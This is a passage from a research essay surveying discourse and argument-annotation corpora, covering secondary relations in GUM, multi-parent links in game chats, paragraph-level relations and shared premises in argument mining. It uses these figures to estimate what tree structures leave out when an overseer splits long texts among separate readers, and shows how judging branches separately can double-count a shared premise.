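| Evidence | The satellite makes the reader more likely to believe the nucleus | 26 | 755 | 3.4% |
| List | The units are parallel and equally important | 88 | 3,795 | 2.3% |
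| Background | The satellite helps the reader understand the nucleus | 7 | 1,078 | 0.6% |

(These counts seem to cover only about nine-tenths of the corpus, because another table in the same paper has 518 conditions. That should make little difference to the shares.)

An anonymous reviewer objected that a share under 4% might mean secondary relations are nearly negligible. Zeldes and colleagues replied that these relations can be very important, depending on what one is studying, and pointed to the figures for results and concessions.

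The reply is convincing for somebody checking reasoning. Suppose a report says that a bridge passed inspection, but that the inspectors could not reach one of its piers. The concession shows that the second fact limits the first. If a tree records the second fact only as a comment, a summarizer that deletes satellites may remove it, and the bridge will look safer than the report says. Results and causes matter because, if a premise turns out to be false, the checker needs to know which conclusions depend on it. Losing a piece of background may make a text harder to follow, but the argument usually still holds.

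However, the ranking in the table partly reflects how writers signal each relation. Only 42% of the relations in GUM's explanation class, which includes evidence and justification, have any signal. A tree could therefore omit many pieces of evidence without leaving an orphan connective for annotators to find.

### What 3.37% does not measure

Zeldes and colleagues required a clear signal for a secondary relation because annotators already find it hard to agree on discourse relations. This requirement leads to an undercount, since about 37% of the relations in GUM have no signal, and many of the others have signals, such as a repeated word, that are too weak to justify a secondary relation.

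The orphans make up 12.9% of GUM's connectives, which gives a rough estimate of the undercount. If writers used connectives equally often for relations inside and outside the tree, the tree would be missing about 13% of all relations. This estimate may be too high, because a reader who has already seen one relation between two passages might need a connective to notice another.

Research on unmarked relations also suggests that the tree omits more than 3.37%. *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes a shift towards giving such relations several labels, because the same two passages can often be related in more than one way. Zeldes and colleagues have discussed letting annotators add secondary relations where the writer left out a connective that would fit.

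The count leaves out some relations that have a connective. One sentence in GUM says that if you live near a big city, it is easier to attract customers than if you live in a rural area. The second "if" introduces a condition, but the clause it applies to ("than it would be") is missing. A secondary relation can only join parts that already exist in the tree, so this "if" doesn't get one.

The 3.37% includes secondary relations that join units the tree already joins, as in the examples about equality and arrogant people, where they add a second meaning to an existing link. It also includes links between parts of the text that the tree keeps separate. Because it combines the two, it is not a rate of crossing and does not settle the disagreement between the Graphbank's 12.5% and the Penn corpus's 0.12%. A fairer comparison may now be possible, because *GDTB* (2024) added Penn-style relations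 to GUM, and researchers could count crossings under both methods in the same texts.

Trees can also contain links that are barely relations. The annotation guidelines for GUM require one complete tree per document, even if the document covers unrelated topics. Annotators join the unrelated parts, or "islands", at the top of the tree with a catch-all label, which they often use for the sections of a travel guide or an academic paper. The tree makes the sections of such a document look more connected than they are and omits some of the real connections between their parts.

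### How well annotators agree

Annotators agree well on which words are connectives, but much less on secondary relations. In a first trial on 24 GUM texts, they agreed on which two parts of the text a secondary relation joins in only 31% of cases. After Zeldes and colleagues made the guidelines more explicit, a second trial on 12 texts gave better results:

| What had to match | First trial | Second trial |
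|---|---|---|
| The two parts joined | .311 | .529 |
| The direction as well | .279 | .490 |
| The label | .223 | .412 |

Agreement on secondary relations was .412, compared with about .571 for the relations in ordinary trees. Zeldes and colleagues consider .412 substantial, since secondary relations include some of the hardest cases and few easy ones such as relative clauses. Still, two annotators working separately would disagree about the label more often than not. One of the paper's authors later reviewed the whole corpus, which probably made the final counts more consistent but also more dependent on one person's judgement.

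The disagreements in the first trial were often about whether "And" or "So" at the start of a spoken sentence was a connective. These words give video blogs their high rate, so the 6.56% figure is probably less reliable than the figures for written genres.

### Can software find the missing relations?

Zeldes and colleagues built a simple system to detect secondary relations. It takes a tree and a list of connectives, generates possible links, and uses a language model to estimate which link each connective signals. They tested it on 24 texts. Its full score, which requires the correct parts, direction and label, was .184 when the system was given a correct tree and correct information about grammar and connectives. The score fell to .030 when another program predicted these inputs.

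The predicted tree caused most of the drop. With a correct tree but predicted grammar and connectives, the system still scored .174. A predicted tree often lacks relations that belong in it. If the system adds one of these as a secondary relation, it has identified a real link, but it loses points both for adding a secondary relation that the annotators did not have and for the errors that remain in the tree. The system also had fewer than 1,000 examples to learn from.

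Tree parsers have not improved enough since then to remove this obstacle. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) compared current parsers on a newer version of GUM. With the units supplied, the best full score for trees was 51.4 out of 100, compared with 48.2 for the parser in the earlier experiment, which used an older version of the corpus. The parsers also miss larger groupings more often. On Wall Street Journal articles, the trained parsers found 91–94% of groups of two units, but the best of them found only 58.7% of groups of nine to sixteen. A secondary relation that joins large parts of a text would depend on these larger groupings.

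Large language models did worse when Gessler and Zeldes gave them examples in the prompt instead of training them for the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 18.3 on GUM with the units supplied. It failed to produce a usable tree for 15 of the 32 texts. Formatting was not the only problem, since a version of Qwen 3.5 that could produce only well-formed trees scored 20.1. Gessler and Zeldes chose models with downloadable weights to make their results reproducible, so the strongest closed models might do better. Gessler and Zeldes did not score secondary relations.

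Language models are much better at labelling a link that somebody has already found. In the competition described in *The 4th Shared Task on Discourse Relation Parsing and Treebanking (DISRPT 2025)* (Braud, Li and colleagues, 2025), systems received two linked passages and chose one of 17 labels. The data covered 16 languages and included GUM. The best system, described in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used a model with about four billion parameters and chose the correct label about 71% of the time. *RAG-RST* (Sediqin and Argamon, 2026) reports a similar result for a strong language model without special training, which scored .738 at labelling relations between given pairs of units and .788 when the prompt included similar examples that annotators had labelled.

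These scores mostly cover ordinary relations, and the systems did not have to discover that the two passages were related. An overseer could get useful answers by asking a model how two passages relate, but would still need a way to decide which pairs to ask about, since even a text of 100 units has 4,950 possible pairs.

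## Group conversations and long documents

Most of the texts counted so far had a single author, who could finish one point before starting the next. In a group chat, several people type at once, and nobody arranges the messages. In STAC, a much-studied collection of such chats, a tree leaves out at least 9% of the links between messages, even if links in the tree may cross. Most links in these chats are short, however, so a reader of one chunk would usually see both ends. In a long document, a link may fit a tree but have ends too far apart for one reader to see both.

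### Bargaining over sheep and clay

The STAC chats come from an online version of The Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players trade resources to build roads and settlements. Asher, Hunter and colleagues explain in *Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue* that players had to negotiate their trades in a chat window before carrying them out in the game, though they also chatted about other things. The 2016 release has 10,678 discourse units in 1,081 dialogues, annotated as graphs in the style of Segmented Discourse Representation Theory. Four annotators with no special knowledge of linguistics made the first version, and experts revised it in at least five stages. The first annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.72 on which units are linked and 0.58 on the labels.

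In one exchange, a player asks whether anyone will trade wheat for a sheep. Three others decline, and the first player answers all of them with a single "kk I'll take my chances then" ("kk" means "okay, cool"). Each refusal links back to the question, and the last message links back to each refusal. That makes six links among five messages, but a tree with five messages can have only four. *Discourse parsing for multi-party chat dialogues* (Afantenos, Kow and colleagues, 2015) treats exchanges like this as a strong reason to annotate group chat with graphs.

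A defender of trees could handle this case the way Egg and Redeker handled lists, by joining the three refusals into one group, attaching the group to the question, and attaching the last message to the group. That works here because only a side remark about sheep interrupts the refusals. It fails when a separate conversation runs between them, because the group would no longer cover an unbroken stretch of text.

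These chats do contain separate conversations. In another excerpt, a player called LJ offers sheep for clay. GW declines, then asks how people know about the league they are playing in. A third player writes "no", which answers LJ's offer, and LJ then answers GW's question by mentioning the trials. The link between "no" and the offer crosses the link between GW's question and LJ's answer. A reader whose chunk began at GW's question would see "no" as a baffling reply to it. Afantenos and colleagues list seven links that cross another link in this 16-message excerpt. They call crossings commonplace in group chat but give no rate for the whole corpus, so their frequency can't be compared with the 12.5% and 0.12% from newspapers.

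Other links connect chat messages to events in the game. One player writes "touché" because another has just played a card to steal a resource from them. *Modelling Structures for Situated Discourse*, by Asher, Hunter and Thompson, describes how the annotators first worked on the chat messages alone and only later added the game events. The game record also shows things that can't be learned from the chat. For example, when one player asks for ore, another replies "nope sorry" while holding two ore.

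### How much a tree leaves out

Afantenos and colleagues got the 9% by considering a perfect parser that has to output a tree. Even given every link the annotators drew, it could recover at most 91% of them. Their tree-building method allows links to cross, so the missing 9% comes from messages with more than one parent. The projective trees of Rhetorical Structure Theory, which don't allow crossing links, would lose more.

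Two later papers give similar figures. Chi and Rudnicky (2022), in *Structured Dialogue Discourse Parsing*, discarded 6% of STAC's links to get trees. They kept only the latest parent of each message and let a message that answers no earlier one start its own tree. Thompson, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2024), in *Llamipa*, report that 838 of the 11,398 units (7.4%) in the chat-only training data have more than one parent. Of these, 94 have three parents and 11 have more than three, so a tree would drop at least two links from each of those 105 units.

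All these figures depend on how a researcher counts links to groups of units. Suppose a text says that the French economy is suffering because labour costs are high and investor confidence is low. The two causes explain the suffering together, so the annotators link the suffering to the pair. Most parsers can't handle groups, so researchers have to turn that link into links between single units. They can link the suffering to the first cause only, or to each cause separately.

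*Integer Linear Programming for Discourse Parsing* (Perret, Afantenos and colleagues, 2016) tried three treatments, so we can see how much the choice matters. Its version of the corpus has 10,677 units in 1,091 dialogues, so trees can hold at most 10,677 − 1,091 = 9,586 links.

| Links to a group go to | Links in the corpus | Minimum share a tree leaves out | Found by the tree parser | Found by the new parser |
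|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its first unit only | 10,191 | 5.9% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Every unit, where the meaning allows | 11,734 | 18.3% | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Every unit, always | 13,675 | 29.9% | 52.4% | 64.9% |

(The last two columns are for the test dialogues, about a tenth of the corpus. They ignore the labels on the links.)

Both parsers start from the same statistical model, which scores how likely each pair of units is to be linked. The tree parser then picks the tree with the highest total score. The new parser, which Perret and colleagues describe as the first to predict graphs that aren't trees, picks the highest-scoring set of links that connects all the units and has no cycles. It also needs a limit on the number of links, because every extra link raises the total score, and without a limit the best-scoring graph would link almost every unit to every other.

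Perret and colleagues restricted their new parser to trees in the first row, so that row doesn't compare graphs with trees. In the last row, the new parser finds 12.5 percentage points more of the links, and the share of its links that are correct falls only from 73.7% to 70.3%. But that row exaggerates what a tree loses, because attaching "labour costs" and "investor confidence" separately to the suffering economy suggests that each would be a sufficient explanation, and there is no such claim in the text. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and there the new parser finds 6.3 points more of the links but is three points less accurate.

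Letting a parser draw graphs instead of trees doesn't help much by itself. In *Defining the Right Frontier in Multi-Party Dialogue*, Hunter, Asher and colleagues (2015) tested an earlier graph parser that drew 17,430 links where the annotators had drawn 9,293. It scored lower than a baseline that linked every unit to the one just before it.

### The right frontier

Readers consider only some of the earlier sentences as possible attachment points for the next one. Hunter and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which a child called Rose dumps the cookies on the floor, is sent to her room, and draws all over the kitchen wall. When the events are told in that order, readers can't take the drawing as a second reason for the punishment, although that would make a more sensible story. If the drawing comes before the punishment, they take both acts as the reason.

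The right-frontier constraint is a rule that accounts for this. It allows a new unit to attach only to the following:

- the latest unit
- any unit that a unit on the frontier explains, elaborates on or gives background to, and so on up the chain
- any group that contains a unit on the frontier

Once a story moves on to the next event or to a result, a new sentence can no longer attach to the earlier event alone. Suppose the story opens with "We've been having a rough time" and then gives the cookies, the drawing and the punishment. The next sentence can attach to the punishment, to the whole episode or to the opening remark, but not to the cookies alone. The units that are still available are called the right frontier because they lie along the right edge of a drawing of the discourse tree.

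If texts always obeyed the constraint, an overseer could give a reader who starts halfway through a document only the frontier. Single-author texts nearly always obey it. In *Testing SDRT's Right Frontier*, Afantenos and Asher (2010) found that about 95% of attachments in about 100 documents did, and they attributed the apparent exceptions to annotation errors.

In the game chats, 1,536 of 9,293 links (16.5%) break the rule. Hunter and colleagues then gave each speaker a separate frontier, starting from their latest unit, and the violations fell to 447 (4.8%). This version makes sense of the three refusals, since each is the latest thing its author said. The annotators weren't trying to make the rule succeed, since the first four had no instructions about it and the experts knew of it but decided not to enforce it. Some of the improvement is automatic, though, because an average dialogue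 has only ten units, so a rule with three or four starting points forbids much less than a rule with one.

The remaining violations include cases where the same two people carry on two conversations at once. While LJ and GW are discussing a trade, LJ asks whether GW took a logic course. GW says no, not being a student, and soon afterwards proposes an exchange of "1 for 1?". LJ writes "ahhh ok, never mind", which is about the logic course, and then "sure", which accepts the trade. If a chunk ended between these two messages, its reader would probably report that LJ had turned the trade down. Hunter and colleagues add that even annotators could disagree about where "never mind" belongs.

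Only 3.3% of the tree parser's links break the single-frontier rule, compared with 16.5% of the annotators' links. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the parser misses most of the links that reach back past another speaker. A tree with crossing links could include many of these, but the parser misses them because it tends to link near neighbours.

### Newer dialogue corpora

Units with several parents are about three times as common in the Minecraft Structured Dialogue Corpus, in which an "architect" types instructions to a "builder", who places coloured blocks in the video game Minecraft. The annotators treated both the messages and the builder's moves as units. Thompson and colleagues counted 4,789 units with several parents among the 21,822 in the training data, or 22%.

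In a typical case, the builder places two blue blocks and asks "like that?", and the architect replies "not quite", which both answers the question and corrects the placement. The builder's next move results from the correction and replaces the earlier move. The correction and the two moves therefore form a triangle with three links. A tree connecting three units has only two links, so it must omit either the reason for the new move or the fact that it replaced the old one, even though no links cross and the units may be close together. Records of AI agents at work contain the same mixture of instructions, actions and corrections, so they may be closer to this corpus than to newspaper articles.

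Thompson and colleagues also measured what a reader loses by seeing two units without the text between them. They trained two versions of the language model Llama 3 to find links. One was given only the pair of units. The other, Llamipa, was also given up to 15 earlier units and the links it had already found among them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pair-only version scored 0.82 for finding links and Llamipa scored 0.88. The gap was much wider for "narration" links, which in this corpus join one main instruction to the next, across all the questions and corrections in between. For finding and labelling these links, the pair-only version scored 0.54 and Llamipa scored 0.82.

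Some corpora contain no units with several parents. Thompson and colleagues found none in Molweni, a collection of technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and Chi and Rudnicky converted it to trees without discarding any links. People asking for technical help presumably do sometimes reply to two people at once, so the absence may reflect how the annotators worked more than how people chat.

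*In Search of the Lost Arch* (Cai, King and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Dependency Dialogue Acts corpus, which shows how much the setting matters. The corpus has 33 group dialogues with just over 9,000 units, and its annotators could link a unit to several earlier ones.

| Setting | Units | Average distance between linked units |
|---|---|---|
| Physics class, spoken | 1,123 | 1.26 |
| Engineering class, spoken | 4,765 | 1.31 |
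| Board game, spoken | 1,922 | 1.48 |
| Online game chats from STAC, typed | 1,267 | 2.46 |

People in the same room mostly respond to whoever has just spoken. Typed messages stay on the screen, which makes it easier to answer one from several messages back.

Cai and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to find the links without training it for the task. On the typed chats, it scored 0.76 and human annotators scored 0.90. When the label also had to be right, GPT-4o scored 0.27 and the annotators scored 0.69. The human scores are probably a little high, because the annotators' own work was used to make the answer key, and current models would probably do better than GPT-4o. The newest of these corpora, *DraDDP* (2026), adds dialogues with video or sound as well as text. It also uses directed graphs, and two people independently annotated each episode.

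### Relations between paragraphs

Links in group chat are tangled but short. Asher and colleagues found few that reach back more than five turns. The average link spans 2.46 units, so cutting a chat into chunks of 50 units would split only about one link in twenty.

Distance matters more in longer texts, but the largest newspaper corpus, the Penn Discourse Treebank, leaves out many links between paragraphs. Where no connective such as "but" or "however" linked two sentences, its annotators looked for a relation only if the sentences were neighbours in the same paragraph. If a paragraph opens without a connective, the corpus therefore doesn't record how it relates to the text before it. Prasad, Forbes Riley and Lee (2017), in *Towards Full Text Shallow Discourse Relation Annotation*, counted more than 12,000 such openings, which make up 30% of all the places where the corpus could record a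 relation between sentences and 87% of those at a paragraph boundary.

They then annotated 440 of these openings, from 54 articles:

| The paragraph's first sentence | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relates to text other than the sentence just before it | 207 | 47% |
| Has a discourse relation to the sentence just before it | 160 | 36% |
| Continues the discussion of something in that sentence | 62 | 14% |
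| Has no relation to the earlier text | 11 | 3% |

If the same share holds for all 12,000, the corpus is missing between five and six thousand relations that skip at least one sentence. This estimate is rough because Prasad and colleagues chose the articles to cover a range of types and lengths rather than at random. The number is still large compared with the roughly 20,000 relations among which Lee and colleagues found 24 pure crossings, and their search could not have found any crossing that involved the missing relations.

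Many of these relations span a lot of text but still fit in a tree. One article reports that the securities firm Kidder, Peabody seemed close to a meltdown a few months earlier. It then describes an old insider-trading scandal and a series of executive departures, and the next paragraph begins "Now, the firm says it's at a turning point." The turning point contrasts with the meltdown. The sentences between them only add detail about the meltdown, so they sit below it in the tree, and the long link doesn't cross any others. But a reader whose chunk started at the turning point still wouldn't know about the meltdown.

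Other cases do cause trouble for a tree. Prasad and colleagues discuss an article that runs, in paraphrase:

1. Federal prosecutors are concluding fewer cases with trials.
2. A new study found this.
3. One of its authors says it probably means more plea bargains.
4. The share of cases ending in trial fell from 18% to 9%.
5. The study covered 11 prosecutors' offices.
6. The Justice Department rejects the implication that its prosecutors are more willing to plea bargain.

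Unit 6 responds to unit 3, but the article's tree in the RST Discourse Treebank attaches unit 6 to all the preceding text, in which unit 1 is the most important unit. Under the nuclearity principle, the tree therefore implies that the department disputes the study's main finding, that fewer cases go to trial. A summary built from the tree's top units would report that denial, although the department was objecting to one author's interpretation of the finding. Linking unit 6 directly to unit 3 would fix this, but the link would cross another if unit 5, which describes what the study covered, attaches to unit 2, where the study first appears.

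Long links are also harder to annotate, which helps explain why the corpora have so few. In a trial on 103 openings, the two annotators agreed on the type of relation and at least roughly on its extent in 61% of the cases that both considered adjacent and 47% of those that both considered non-adjacent. They could resolve nearly all their differences by discussion, but this took twice as long for the non-adjacent relations. Prasad and colleagues therefore decided that future annotators should only note that such a relation exists, without working out where it leads.

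### Contracts, code and books

All of these texts are short, but an overseer may have to check a novel, a contract of several hundred pages, a large program or the record of an agent that has worked for a week. We can't assume that the rates from news and chat apply to these longer texts, because long documents depend on kinds of link that barely occur in a short article. We can use the form of these links to work out how they affect a tree, but not how common they are.

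In a novel, most long links are references to people and things. A pronoun or name links to an earlier mention of the same character, possibly hundreds of pages back. For one character, these links form a chain, which is a tree. When two characters appear by turns, their chains cross repeatedly. A reader who starts at chapter 30 has to know who "the doctor" is, whether or not these references count as discourse structure.

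Contracts and statutes define their terms once and use them throughout. A tree can represent one definition with a hundred uses by making the definition the parent of every clause that relies on it, but it can't represent a clause that relies on two definitions, because that clause would have two parents. Cross-references can also create cycles. If clause 9 applies "subject to clause 14" and clause 14 makes an exception for payments under clause 9, each clause depends on the other, so the contract isn't even a directed acyclic graph. Neither clause has a settled meaning until somebody reads the two together, and in a long contract they could easily go to different readers.

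The files in a program usually don't form a tree. A file usually relies on several others, and several others may rely on it, so some files have more than one parent whichever way the arrows are drawn. A reviewer can't tell whether a change to a shared file is safe without knowing what every file that uses it expects, and those files may be anywhere in the program. These links are easier to find than those in prose because programs usually name the files they rely on, so software can list them without annotators. Numbered clauses and capitalised defined terms offer some of the same help in contracts. The link between Kidder's meltdown and its turning point has no such marker, so someone has to read both paragraphs to find it.

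## Arguments that share premises, attack each other or run in circles

Two claims in an argument can depend on each other, as two clauses of a contract can. Several claims can also share a premise, just as several files in a program can rely on the same file. An overseer needs to know about these links because they determine which other claims are weakened when one statement is in doubt. In a collection of online comments where annotators could link a premise to several claims, at least 15% of supporting statements support more than one thing. If an overseer judges the branches of an argument separately when they share a premise, the overseer can count that premise twice and end up much too confident.

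### Support, attack and undercutting

One short text about alternative medicine contains most of the links that an argument graph can have. It belongs to a collection of 112 brief argumentative texts, which Stede, Afantenos and colleagues (2016) describe in *Parallel Discourse Annotations on a Corpus of Short Texts*. In paraphrase:

1. Health insurers should cover alternative treatments.
2. Clinical trials may not have proved that all of them work.
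3. But they have shown benefits when used alongside conventional medicine.
4. Many general practitioners offer them anyway.
5. Nobody would want to question those doctors' expertise.

Statement 1 is the main claim, and statement 2 rebuts it, which means it counts directly against the claim. Statement 3 denies that the missing trial evidence is a good reason to refuse cover, without denying that the evidence is missing. This is undercutting, an attack on the inference from one statement to another.

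Statements 4 and 5 are linked premises, which support a claim only together. An insurer can learn little from what doctors offer unless the doctors know what they are doing. Premises are independent if each supports the claim without the other.

An overseer can't combine verdicts on two premises without knowing whether they are linked, so that the claim needs both, or whether either would be enough. Suppose each premise holds with probability 0.8, independently of the other. If they are linked, the claim has support with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If either would be enough, the probability is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

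*Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) also describes chains of reasoning and "divergent" arguments, in which one premise supports several claims. In the table below, a statement's parent is whatever it supports or attacks.

| Arrangement | Does it fit in a tree? |
|---|---|
| A chain, in which A supports B and B supports C | Yes |
| Independent premises for one claim | Yes |
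| Linked premises for one claim | Yes, if the tree can group them |
| A one-way attack on a claim | Yes |
| Undercutting | Only if the inference is itself a node |
| One premise for several claims | No, because the premise has several parents |
| Mutual attack or circular support | No, because a path leads back to its start |

An undercut doesn't fit in an ordinary tree because it targets a link, and the links in a tree join only nodes. Stede and colleagues therefore redirected each undercut to the statement at the start of the attacked link, so statement 3 attacks statement 2. The label "undercut" keeps the meaning clear. However, much of the research on finding arguments automatically distinguishes only support from attack, and without the label, statement 3 looks like a denial that trial evidence is missing. Undercuts make up 63 of the 171 attacks in the collection.

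The redirection also works only if every statement has just one parent. Suppose the missing trial evidence counted both against insurance cover and against letting clinics advertise the treatments. An arrow from statement 3 to statement 2 would no longer show which of the two inferences statement 3 attacks.

### Corpora that allow only trees

The counts from discourse corpora can't show how often arguments share premises, because a text's discourse structure can differ from its argument structure. Stede and colleagues compared the argument graphs of their short texts with Rhetorical Structure Theory trees for the same texts. Only 60% of the links matched, and 72% of the rebuttals had no counterpart in the discourse tree.

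The argument graphs of these 112 texts are all trees. Together they contain 576 statements and 464 links, the number expected for 112 separate trees (576 − 112 = 464). This is weak evidence about ordinary arguments, because the annotation scheme gave each statement at most one parent. The texts were also unusual, since most came from an experiment in which people wrote texts of about five segments on a set question, made every segment relevant and included at least one possible objection.

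Stab and Gurevych's much larger corpus has 402 student essays from an online forum, containing 751 major claims (the writers' overall positions), 1,506 claims and 3,832 premises. Each premise had to support or attack exactly one claim or one other premise. Stab and Gurevych reasoned that essay writers usually start with a position, then collect claims for it and premises for each claim, which makes shared premises and circles unlikely. They also cited the view that a divergent argument, in which one premise supports two claims, is equivalent to two separate arguments. But they acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence about the shape of arguments. They knew of only one relevant study, which found that 5.26% of arguments in political speeches were divergent.

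Stab and Gurevych wrote an essay on cloning to illustrate their scheme. One of its premises is that doctors can grow organs from a patient's own stem cells. The annotation marks this premise as support for the statement that the organs will match the patient's tissue. The premise arguably also supports a later statement, that growing organs by cloning shortens the wait for a transplant, but the rule does not allow that second link.

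Kawarada, Hirao and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Mining as a Text-to-Text Generation Task*, counted the statements with more than one parent in three corpora. They found none among the 6,089 statements in the student essays. The annotators had no way to record a second parent, so this result can't be evidence that arguments are trees.

Some shared premises may show up as disagreements between annotators. Stab and Gurevych's annotators agreed less often on what a premise supports when a paragraph contained several claims or a chain of reasoning. Some of these disagreements are surely mistakes, but if a premise supports two claims and each annotator has to pick one, they can choose differently without either being wrong.

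Even the essays had to be changed slightly to form trees. A writer often states the major claim in both the introduction and the conclusion, so each claim could have several major claims as parents. *Neural End-to-End Learning for Computational Argumentation Mining* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2017) describes linking every claim to just one major claim and joining the major claims under an artificial root. Software can restore the original links from this tree. But if a premise supports two different claims and one of those links is dropped, software can't restore it, because there is no general rule for working out which claim it led to.

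### Corpora that allow graphs

The Cornell eRulemaking Corpus (CDCP) contains 731 online comments on proposed American rules for debt collectors. *Argument Mining with Structured SVMs and RNNs* (Niculae, Park and Cardie, 2017) gives an example in which a commenter points out that most companies have rules about personal calls during working hours. This premise supports the statement that colleagues may report a debtor who keeps getting collectors' calls at work. It also supports a proposal that collectors should end a call when they learn that the debtor is at work. A tree would have to omit one of these links or include the premise twice.

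Annotators of clinical-trial abstracts could also give a statement several parents. *Transformer-based Argument Mining for Healthcare Applications* (Mayer, Cabrio and Villata, 2020) describes this corpus, whose largest part is 500 abstracts about tumours. The table compares those 500 abstracts with the comments and the two corpora of trees. Kawarada and colleagues made the counts for the essays, comments and abstracts.

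| | Essays | Short texts | Comments | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several parents allowed? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Statements | 6,089 | 576 | 4,931 | 3,279 |
| Links | 3,832 | 464 | 1,220 | 2,060 |
| Statements with several parents | 0 | 0 | 160 | 31 |
| Share of all statements | 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of statements with any parent | 0% | 0% | at least 15.1% | at least 1.5% |

The last row is more useful because most statements in the comments don't support anything. The 160 statements with several parents each have at least two links, so at most 1,220 − 160 = 1,060 statements can have any parent, and 160 is 15.1% of 1,060. Turning the comments into trees would mean dropping at least 160 of the 1,220 links, or 13%.

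Other published figures for the comments are higher. Niculae and colleagues report that over 20% of comments contain structures that a tree forbids. However, they added a link from A to C wherever A supports B and B supports C, which gives A two parents even in an ordinary chain. The 20% figure probably includes these added links, because without them the 160 statements would have to be spread across at least 147 different comments to reach it. Morio, Ozaki and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Argument Mining with Cross-corpora Multi-task Learning*, also included the added links, and their figure of 4.29% comes to about 205 statements instead of 160.

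The comments may also contain links that the annotators missed. Park and Cardie's *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments* reports that agreement between annotators on the links was only 0.44 after correcting for chance. About three-quarters of the links join neighbouring statements, which Park and Cardie suggest is partly because annotators notice nearby links more easily. The corpus records only support, so it can't show how often commenters attack a claim.

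Shared premises are rarer in the clinical abstracts, where several measurements often support one conclusion. In one lung cancer trial, five statements about weight, muscle strength and blood protein all support the claim that a treatment was beneficial. A tree can represent this structure well, yet Morio and colleagues classify only 31.4% of the abstracts as trees. Shared premises can explain at most 31 of the 343 abstracts that are not trees. Most of the others presumably contain statements with no link to the rest, which is not a problem for an overseer who can judge those statements separately.

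Crossing links occur in 30% of the abstracts but only 5% of the comments, although shared premises are much more common in the comments. Reordering a text can remove a crossing, as in the schools passage, but it can't change whether a premise is shared.

The abstracts also contain attacks that are easy to misread. One reports that acupuncture was associated with 0.8 fewer hot flashes a day than a sham treatment, but that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Mayer and colleagues' scheme labels the second statement an attack on the first. The attack weakens the inference that acupuncture works, but the measurement may still be accurate. A checker who saw only the label "attack" might throw out the measurement.

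### Repetition and circles

Debates contain another form of sharing, because speakers repeat themselves. In *QT30*, Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues (2022) annotated 30 episodes of the BBC programme *Question Time*, where an audience questions politicians and other public figures. Of the 10,818 relations between statements, 48% are support, 9.4% are conflict and 42.6% are rephrasing, which includes answers to questions as well as repeated claims. Repeating a claim gives no new reason to believe it, but reviewers who each see a different version could count the versions as separate support.

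The annotators divided each transcript into 40 to 80 excerpts of about 150 to 250 words, annotated them one at a time, and then looked for links between excerpts. Over 90% of the links stay within one excerpt. This is encouraging for an overseer who splits a debate into chunks, but annotating one excerpt at a time may have raised the figure, since links within an excerpt were easier to see. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues note that references back to earlier points are an important part of a debate.

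There is much less evidence on circular arguments. The essay scheme excludes them, and Niculae and colleagues built software that rules them out because they think well-formed arguments shouldn't contain cycles. That assumption is sensible for software that analyses good arguments, but an overseer also has to catch bad ones. A parser that can't output a circle will leave out a link, which makes a circular argument look acceptable.

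Current methods may not find the other links reliably either. Morio, Ozaki and colleagues point out in *Towards Better Non-Tree Argument Mining* (2020) that much of the earlier software assumed trees and so couldn't simply be applied to the comments. Kawarada and colleagues trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to find statements and their links without assuming trees. For links, it scored 61 out of 100 on whole essays, 48 on clinical abstracts and 34 on comments. Links join about 3% of the possible pairs of statements in the comments, compared with 17% within paragraphs of the essays, so shared premises aren't necessarily the reason for the low score on comments. The model was based on one from 2022, and newer models would probably do better.

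### Counting one premise twice

Suppose a claim rests on a single premise that holds with probability 0.7. Two inferences lead from the premise to the claim, and either would be enough to establish it. Each inference is sound with probability 0.9, independently of the other.

An overseer gives each inference, along with the premise, to a different reviewer. Both reviewers correctly report that their branch holds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the overseer treats the branches as independent, the probability that at least one holds is

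1 − (1 − 0.63)² = 0.86.

But there is only one premise, and if it fails, both branches fail together. The correct calculation counts it once:

0.7 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.69.

The first calculation treats the premise as if it could be false in one branch and true in the other. Its answer is also impossible, because the two branches can't make the claim more secure than the premise they both depend on. Adding branches makes the error worse. With ten, the first calculation gives 0.99995, while the correct answer is still about 0.7. This is the danger in Bowkis and colleagues' example of ten safety papers that share an unstated assumption.

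A shared premise can also make an overseer too cautious. If the claim needs both inferences, as it would with linked premises, judging them separately gives 0.63² = 0.40, but the correct figure is 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. The overseer has counted the doubt about the shared premise twice. Lowering every combined score as a precaution would therefore correct some errors and worsen others.

These calculations also show the limits of treating a divergent argument as several separate ones. If one premise supports two different claims, a reviewer can judge each claim correctly from a copy of the premise. But to judge whether both claims hold, or at least one of them, the reviewer has to take into account that they share the premise. In the debt-collection comment, for instance, a reader could separately check the point about colleagues and the proposal about ending calls, but a reader who found that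 few companies have rules about personal calls would have to reconsider both.

### Unfolding a graph into a tree

Any argument graph without cycles can become a tree if each shared premise appears once for every route that leads to it. When a statement in a comment had two parents, Kawarada and colleagues let their language model either write it twice, with one parent each time, or write it once and list both parents. Copying adds little text to these comments, which average fewer than seven statements.

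When an argument graph is turned into a tree by copying shared premises, the tree grows exponentially if those premises occur one below another. Suppose a conclusion has two supporting arguments that both rely on the same intermediate result, which itself has two supporting arguments with a shared basis, and so on for *k* steps. Each step doubles the number of routes, so the tree contains 2^*k* copies of the lowest premise. For *k* = 20, the graph has 61 statements, but the tree has 4,194,301, including 1,048,576 copies of the lowest premise.

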